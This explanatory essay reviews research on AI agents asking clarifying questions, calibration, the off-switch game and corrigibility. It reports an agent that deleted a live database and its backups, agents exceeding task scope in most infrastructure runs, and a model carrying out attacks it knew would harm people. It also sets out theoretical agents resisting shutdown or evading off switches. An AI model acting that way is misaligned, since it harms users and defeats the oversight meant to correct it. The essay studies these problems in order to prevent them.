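Since $F-J$ is never more than 1, the gain can't exceed the share of runs in which an agent asked. The gain was 24.1 points for missing goals, so agents asked in at least 24% of those runs. For missing constraints, $J$ is always 0 and $F$ averages 0.765, so a gain of 3.2 points means that agents asked in about 4% of runs, assuming that they asked on tasks of average difficulty. An agent can carry on without noticing that it hasn't been told about a rule, but it gets stuck without a goal and so has a reason to ask.

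The estimates assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then does as well as if it had known it from the start, so real answers would probably help less than estimated.

The two GPT-5.6 models did best on complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five on unclear ones, so skill at well-described tasks is a poor guide to how well a model handles unclear requests. Results can also vary when the same unclear request is repeated. DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40% of the unclear cases, but all three times in only 11%.

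The harness affects how often an agent asks. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with unclear requests when using the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5–10.7% with the other three. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its developer's own harness as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after describing what it would do. They suspect the difference depends on whether the harness gives the model a dedicated tool for asking the user. If so, developers could fairly easily get existing models to ask more questions.

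An agent that always asks would catch every vague request, but it would also ask needlessly about clear ones. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask, therefore reports two figures. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it was right about whether it needed to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in accuracy.

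### Agents at work

Unclear requests are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

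These were the common reasons, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
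| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of Claude Code's stops is to clarify a vague request. It stops far more often to offer a choice between approaches, and presumably the user hadn't yet made many of those choices. Benchmarks with a single right answer leave out this kind of question. Users most often interrupt to supply context, some of which Claude Code could have asked for.

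Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The company acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect when it stops. Claude also did the classifying. Measuring calibration would require checking whether the steps Claude took without asking were the ones users wanted.

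### Giving the agent the odds

To ask sensibly, an agent has to weigh how likely it is to be wrong against the effort of finding out. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model can do this when given numbers for both. Its tasks involve uncertainty about facts and files rather than a person's intentions, but the trade-off is the same.

The simplest task is a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can open a box to check it, which multiplies the final reward by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, or commit to a box. The best strategy is to commit to a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the most likely one. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed this strategy in 94% of games when the prompt stated the probabilities and in 23% when it didn't. When the prompt stated them but the model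 couldn't reason before answering, it followed the strategy in 20% of games. This is the more informative comparison with the 94%, because nobody could follow the strategy reliably without the probabilities.

In real tasks, someone has to estimate the probabilities. For factual questions, the team asked the model how confident it was and corrected its answers using held-out data. This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3. The agent could answer from memory or first look up a document at a cost. If $p_{\text{da}}$ is the chance of a correct direct answer and $p_{\text{ret}}$ the chance after looking something up, it should look things up when

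$$\gamma\,p_{\text{ret}}\ \ge\ p_{\text{da}}.$$

Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 20% from memory and 60% with a document, and looking it up halves the reward. The expected reward is then 0.30 for looking it up and 0.20 for answering directly.

On 1,000 questions, an agent that never looked anything up earned an average reward of 0.226, and one that always did earned 0.213. Letting the model decide when to look things up raised the reward to 0.283, and adding the calibrated estimates raised it to 0.293. In another task, the agent had to read data files whose format it could only guess from the filename. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always ran a test before its first attempt, however large the penalty for testing. Training with estimated probabilities in the prompt produced an agent that adapted to the penalty, and raised the reward from 0.259 to 0.268.

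Both improvements are about 3.5%. They show that a small model can use calibrated estimates, but a wrong answer only gets zero reward. The rewards therefore don't account for the serious harm done by mistakes like wrongly deleting a database, which matters most for safety.

Adding harm changes the answer considerably. Suppose a correct action is worth 1, a wrong one costs $L$, a question costs $c$, and the user always answers correctly. If the agent's best guess is right with probability $p$, acting is worth $p-(1-p)L$ and asking is worth $1-c$. The agent should therefore ask when

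$$1-p\ >\ \frac{c}{1+L}.$$

With $c=0.05$, an agent that risks only wasted work ($L=0$) should ask when it is more than 5% unsure. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm as success does good ($L=99$), it should ask when it is more than 0.05% unsure. A few hundred past requests are too few to verify 99.95% confidence, so for such actions it is simpler to ask every time. The agents tested by Ji and colleagues behaved almost as if $L$ were the same for every task.

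### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) warned that an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" might delete the files. OpenAI told the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

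The version of October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions run out. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. The new Spec has rules for each kind of unclear request:

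- If the wording is ambiguous, the model should cover all the plausible readings where it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the guidance.
- If instructions conflict, a chain of command determines which apply. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.
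- If the user might decide differently on reflection, the model can raise this, for example before it sends an angry email. But it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

The last rule limits what calibration can justify. The choice is still the user's, even if a model is right 95% of the time when it predicts that users would regret such an email.

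The principle relevant to irreversible actions is that the model should control and communicate its side effects. OpenAI expanded this guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But Mowshowitz points out that the company also moved the principle from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, so a user can now explicitly tell the model to set it aside. A related rule, which stays at root level, requires the model to treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. This matters because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a test could delete real files.

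Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. Claude Code also requires the user to approve every action by default, reversible or not, so this safeguard doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Users can turn it off, just as they can override OpenAI's principle on side effects, so with either company the last protection against an irreversible mistake may depend on a setting the user chose weeks earlier.

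Written rules also describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models may not always follow them. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Should agents ask more or less?

The best argument for asking less is that people stop reading the prompts. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which the company gave as a reason for a mode with fewer prompts. Most of the actions may well be fine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve out of habit. The rate also doesn't measure how often users approve actions they should have stopped, which is what matters.

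Still, users can miss more mistakes when an agent asks for approval too often. Suppose an agent requests approval for 200 actions a day, four of which are mistakes, and the user reads one request in five. On average, they catch fewer than one of the four mistakes. If the agent requested approval for only 20 actions, including the same four, and the user read nine in ten requests, they would catch three or four.

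Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That approach seems right for work that people can undo, and only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of almost a million appeared to be irreversible.

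But 0.8% of a million actions is about 8,000, and stepping in comes too late for those. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the live database and its backups. Car-rental firms that relied on the data could no longer work normally. In their benchmark, agents exceeded the scope of the task in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and in 77% on infrastructure, where one setting can affect many systems. The rate in other areas was 14% to 38%. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in the two riskiest areas and having the operating system block destructive commands until someone confirms them, regardless of the model's output.

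The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of question. Users can easily say yes to "Allow this command?" out of habit, and they learn little from it. To answer "Three branches match, which one should I delete?", they have to name a branch, which supplies the detail whose absence caused most of the wrong actions. Agents could reasonably request far fewer approvals for steps that are easy to undo, and ask more about targets, permissions and anything irreversible.

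How often an agent needs to ask questions depends on how well it recognises its own mistakes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit 750 medical cases and state their confidence, so that a clinician could review the doubtful verdicts. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The study tested checks on finished work, but the same should hold for questions about what somebody wants. If two agents are equally accurate, the one whose doubts better match its errors can interrupt people less often for the same reliability.

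## Is calibrated uncertainty necessary for safe action, and is it enough?

Asking a question takes little effort and can prevent a large loss. The off-switch game extends this to a general argument that machines should be uncertain about what people want.

### The value of asking

The robot chooses between acting at once, switching itself off and letting the person decide. Let $U$ be what the plan is worth to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. A robot that decides alone acts only if the plan is good on average, so it gets $\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$. A robot that waits for someone who stops exactly the bad plans gets $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Waiting is therefore worth

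$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0, so its average is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0. It is zero only if the robot already knows whether the plan would help or harm. Stuart Russell, who wrote the paper with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, made the same idea central to his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

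Suppose an agent is considering deleting a folder. There is a 90% chance that the user no longer needs it, which makes the deletion worth +10, and a 10% chance that it holds their tax records, which makes it worth −50. A question costs 1. Deleting without asking is worth

$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50=4$$

on average, and asking is worth $0.9\times 10-1=8$. A calibrated agent asks. An agent that puts the chance at 99% expects 9.4 from deleting and 8.9 from asking, so it deletes, and in fact gets 4 on average.

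The agent doesn't need accurate probabilities to choose correctly here. With these payoffs, it asks whenever it puts the chance that the user doesn't need the folder between 10% and 98%, so an agent that puts it at 50% also earns 8. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Two robots that agree on those five will act alike even if one is badly calibrated in other ways. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that an agent must hold calibrated uncertainty over its objective to defer, since the agent in the folder example only has to avoid extreme confidence.

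Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how uncertain a robot was and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. When it was more uncertain than that, it had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The argument also needs a person who decides well. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking about the folder is worth $8-14e$, which is worse than deleting without asking once $e$ exceeds about 29%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the person allows a plan worth $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, they show that waiting is worth

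$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{the person overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on the plan's value. The toddler's decision hardly depends on that value, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Other conditions can fail too. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports Garber and colleagues' result that private information can lead even a well-aligned agent to resist shutdown. For example, a self-driving car might detect that a lorry is too close behind for it to stop safely when its passenger tells it to. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that the person's response will reveal their actual preferences.

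### Safety without calibrated beliefs

Some machines avoid harm without estimating what anybody intends. A planner can work out everywhere a person could reach before the robot stops, and keep the robot out of that area. The older version of the SARA shield did this for a robot arm by assuming that people move at up to 2 metres per second. In a simulation by Thumm and colleagues, it stayed well within the usual failure limit for industrial robots.

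However, these regions are much larger than the conformal ones and grow quickly with time. After three seconds, a person who moves at up to 2 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 6 metres, so a car that had to avoid the whole circle would hardly move in a busy street. The method also depends on a judgement that people rarely sprint next to a robot arm, since they can sprint much faster than 2 metres per second. But that judgement is about how people move, not what they want, and designers can make it once and err on the safe side.

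A fixed prohibition can work without any estimate of what the person wants. If a kitchen robot never puts metal in a microwave, it won't start a fire that way, whichever bowl the person meant. But it will sometimes refuse a harmless request, and the rule doesn't protect against dangers the designers didn't think of. The robot must also recognise metal. If it refused every bowl with the slightest chance of being metal, it couldn't heat anything, so the designers have to choose a threshold. The robot then has to estimate how likely the bowl is to be metal, though not what the person wants.

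Reversible actions leave room for wrong guesses. An agent that archives old files instead of deleting them can misunderstand the user without losing the user's tax records. But archiving takes up storage, and some tasks, such as sending a message, can't be done reversibly. The agent also has to predict whether somebody will notice a mistake in time and whether it can be undone. In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted the backups along with the database. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a preference for reversible actions into an agent's goals through a "belief-AUP" penalty, which relies on the agent's beliefs.

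### A duty to stop when told

The simplest safeguard is a machine that stops on command, whatever it believes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, compares this with a robot that treats a stop command as evidence about what the person wants. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

Carey's robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. The faulty robot has the right probabilities for the person's hidden preference, but the risky route looks better to it either way, so it ignores whatever the person says. It loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% are worth at most 2 each and so add at most 1.9, which leaves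 the average negative whatever orders the person gives.

| How the robot treats a stop command | What the faulty robot does | Best average the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence about preferences | Ignores it | Negative |
| Always obeys | Stops | At least 0.9 |
| Always obeys, but can avoid the place where the command works | Goes around that place | Negative |
| Same, with a large reward for stopping | Stops, but so does the working robot | 0 |
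| Same, with a reward equal to what it would have earned by continuing | Stops only if the detour costs something | Positive if it does, otherwise negative |

The robot that always obeys does well because the person can order the safe route and then stop any robot that takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The person can do better by ordering the risky route whenever it is worth 2. But the faulty robot still plans with the wrong goal, and it gets around the command if it can. The reward in the last row, known as utility indifference, fails if the robot gains even slightly from the detour, for example by using the parts of its off switch for something else.

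Carey concludes that designers should put the duty to stop in a small, separate module whose code they can verify, and give the rest of the system a slight incentive to keep that module. Describing such a system seemed feasible to Carey, but the paper doesn't build one. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems that suggest how hard this is. Even agents that meet harmless-looking conditions will often keep people from pressing the shutdown button or get them to press it, and they may do so even when this leaves them worse off.

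A duty to stop is easy to impose on machines that can't interfere with their off switch, such as today's robot arms, and it doesn't require the machine to have beliefs. It does require someone who is watching, has the authority to stop the machine and can react in time. That person then has to judge how likely it is that something is about to go wrong.

### When the model of the person is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the options. Milli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, the robot gets the most value by sometimes disobeying rather than following every order, because it can recognise some of the mistakes.

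The advantage can disappear when the robot's model of what the person cares about is wrong. In simulations with ten options per step, a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still beat blind obedience. Milli and colleagues recommend using the more complex model when in doubt.

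A robot can disobey because its model of what a person wants is missing a feature. Suppose a microwave has low, medium and high settings, and the model scores each one by a weighted sum of heat and speed. Heat and speed rise together, so for any weights, either low or high scores best, or all three tie. If someone likes their food warm but not hot and keeps asking for medium, the robot never concludes that they want medium.

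Milli and colleagues propose a test for this problem. The robot obeys the first few orders (ten in their simulation) and checks how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. With the estimation method they recommend, it should choose that action nearly every time. If it doesn't, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

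The test can't find every error. Carey describes a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the person repeatedly take the good action, predicts this perfectly, and passes the test, but then always takes the bad one itself.

Carey's robot shows that calibration isn't enough for safety, because it fails even though its forecasts always match what it records. Calibration compares forecasts with recorded outcomes, so it can't reveal a mistake in the recording. An annotator's wrong label in the calibration data for a language-model agent goes unnoticed for the same reason. The microwave example doesn't show that calibration is insufficient, since a defender of calibration could reply that a robot with a wrong model isn't calibrated.

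### Agents that have learned enough

An agent that learns from its questions asks fewer of them. In the folder example, it stops asking once it is more than 98% sure. This is right if its confidence is justified, because when the true probability is 99%, deleting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 8.9. The danger is that an agent may have learned the wrong thing and no longer accept correction.

The essay *updated deference*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent has two equally likely theories of what people want, and the ideal outcome under either theory is worthless under the other. Acting on a guess gets half the possible value on average. If people would achieve 60% of the possible value by themselves, the agent does better by letting them switch it off. But it would do better still by avoiding shutdown, finding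 out which theory is right, and acting on it. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

Designers can't easily avoid this problem by making the agent believe that it will never learn the right goal from people. If people's actions reveal nothing about that goal, the agent has little reason to expect people to pursue it well after switching the agent off. And if no evidence could settle which goal is right, the agent maximises the average over its theories, as if it had a fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the basic difficulty when they note that their result assumes the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

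*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, illustrates the objection with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The agent asks which colour they like and then makes the paperclips. The post also includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky.

Russell replies that an agent could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one at the start. If they ruled out the true goal but kept one that achieves 99.9% of the same value, people would probably still be better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Russell adds that "keep observing" is itself an action. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the agent should announce that it plans to do so and let people object.

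Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. According to the post, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected.

Nobody has settled that question, but the exchange shows a weakness in relying on uncertainty to keep the off switch working. People most need the switch when the machine is wrong about what they want, but if the machine is also confident, it has lost the uncertainty that made it defer. Carey makes the same point about programming errors, arguing that an off switch is there for when every other safeguard has failed.

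### What behaviour can't reveal

Calibration about intentions also faces a problem that more data can't solve, because the same behavior can fit more than one explanation. Someone who puts a metal bowl in the microwave may want a warm lunch and have forgotten about the metal, or they may want a fire and have chosen an effective way to start one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is always so. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what they want, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour $\pi$, including all their biases and mistakes:

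$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. An observer who treats every planner as possible therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if they know exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Among the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, and that they want exactly whatever they do at each moment. A sensible explanation has to specify all the person's biases, so it is probably longer. It also has a mirror image that is almost equally simple. If $-p$ is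 the planner that does what $p$ would do with the opposite reward, then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Someone who pursues their goals fairly well behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and pursues them very badly. A machine could therefore predict a person's behaviour with perfect calibration and still be completely wrong about what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that this is "no reason for despair". People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, for instance that hardly anybody wants to set fire to their own kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that designers have to build in some of these "normative assumptions", and they hope that a few will be enough for the machine to infer the rest from data. Asking people what they want helps, but it assumes that their answers reflect their goals. Armstrong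 and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people judge their own values.

In the work on conformal prediction, these assumptions enter through the labels, because an annotator has to interpret a person's behaviour to record what that person meant. This is probably harmless when the choice is between two bowls, but it matters more when an agent has to work out what a person would want in situations nobody has labelled.

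A milder version of the problem remains even if the person is almost perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that suits two goals. Suppose a robot thinks the two goals are equally likely, and the person takes an action that is the single best choice for the first goal but is tied with one other action as the best choice for the second. The robot's belief in the first goal rises only to 2/3, however rational the person is. The robot is still calibrated, because 2/3 is the correct probability, and it can recognize that it has something to ask.

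### Rare disasters and harmful requests

In marginal coverage, every miss has equal weight, whether it leads to a cold lunch or a fatal fire. A calibrated probability is more useful because the machine can multiply it by the size of the loss, but for rare disasters the probability has to be extremely precise. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, and asking a question first means a loss of 5. The expected loss from acting is 10, so the machine should ask. If it estimates the chance at 0.01% instead, it expects a loss of only 1 and acts without asking.

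The estimate is wrong by only 0.09 percentage points, too little to notice in an average calibration error. The recalibrated kitchen predictor of Gaus and colleagues had an error more than forty times as large. Designers would need about 30,000 cases without a disaster to confirm with 95% confidence that the chance is 0.01% or less, and a stricter error rate would require correspondingly more data. For such actions, a prohibition or requiring the AI to ask first is usually better protection.

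The person may also intend harm. In the off-switch game, $U$ is what the plan is worth to the person at the switch, so harm to others counts only as far as that person cares about it. If they want someone dead, a perfectly calibrated machine can infer this, and a clarifying question only confirms it. The 2022 blog post mentions an owner who orders a murder, which it says would take "even more work" to prevent. Such a machine isn't safe in the ordinary sense, even if one calls it safe for its principal and treats protecting others as a separate problem. It needs a limit on what it will do for anyone, which better estimates of its principal's wishes can't provide.

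Finally, a machine may take an action that it can identify as harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that the model often carried out an attack even where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

### The strong and the weak claim

Some machines can act safely among people, or for them, without calibrated uncertainty about what those people intend. The robot arm with the 2-metre-per-second limit does so, at least in simulation. So does an agent that asks before every deletion, provided its user answers correctly. In the folder example, this agent gets the same 8 as the calibrated agent without having any beliefs about the folder.

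These machines are less useful. If only one deletion in 1,000 is unwelcome, the agent that always asks loses 1,000 by asking 1,000 questions, and prevents a single loss of 50. A more defensible version of the strong claim is that a machine can't be both safe and very useful in varied, open-ended work unless it can estimate well when it might be misunderstanding people. This version is consistent with the counterexamples, but the off-switch results don't prove it.

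The weak claim, that calibrated uncertainty makes a given machine safer, is true of overconfident machines that act on their estimates. Correcting the agent that was wrongly 99% sure would make it ask, and its user would keep the tax records. But calibrating an underconfident machine makes it more likely to act without asking, which may be a good trade but isn't safer. Suppose the true chance that the user doesn't need the folder is 99%, but the agent's estimate is 70%. The agent always asks, so it never deletes anything the user needs. After calibration it stops asking, which raises its average from 8.9 to 9.4 but destroys the user's records in 1% of cases.

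Since language models tend to be overconfident, particularly on hard tasks, calibrating them should usually make them safer. The improvement depends on accurate estimates of how bad each mistake would be, good answers from people to the models' questions, and labels that record what people meant. Even if all three conditions hold, the models still need an off switch that works when their estimates are wrong.
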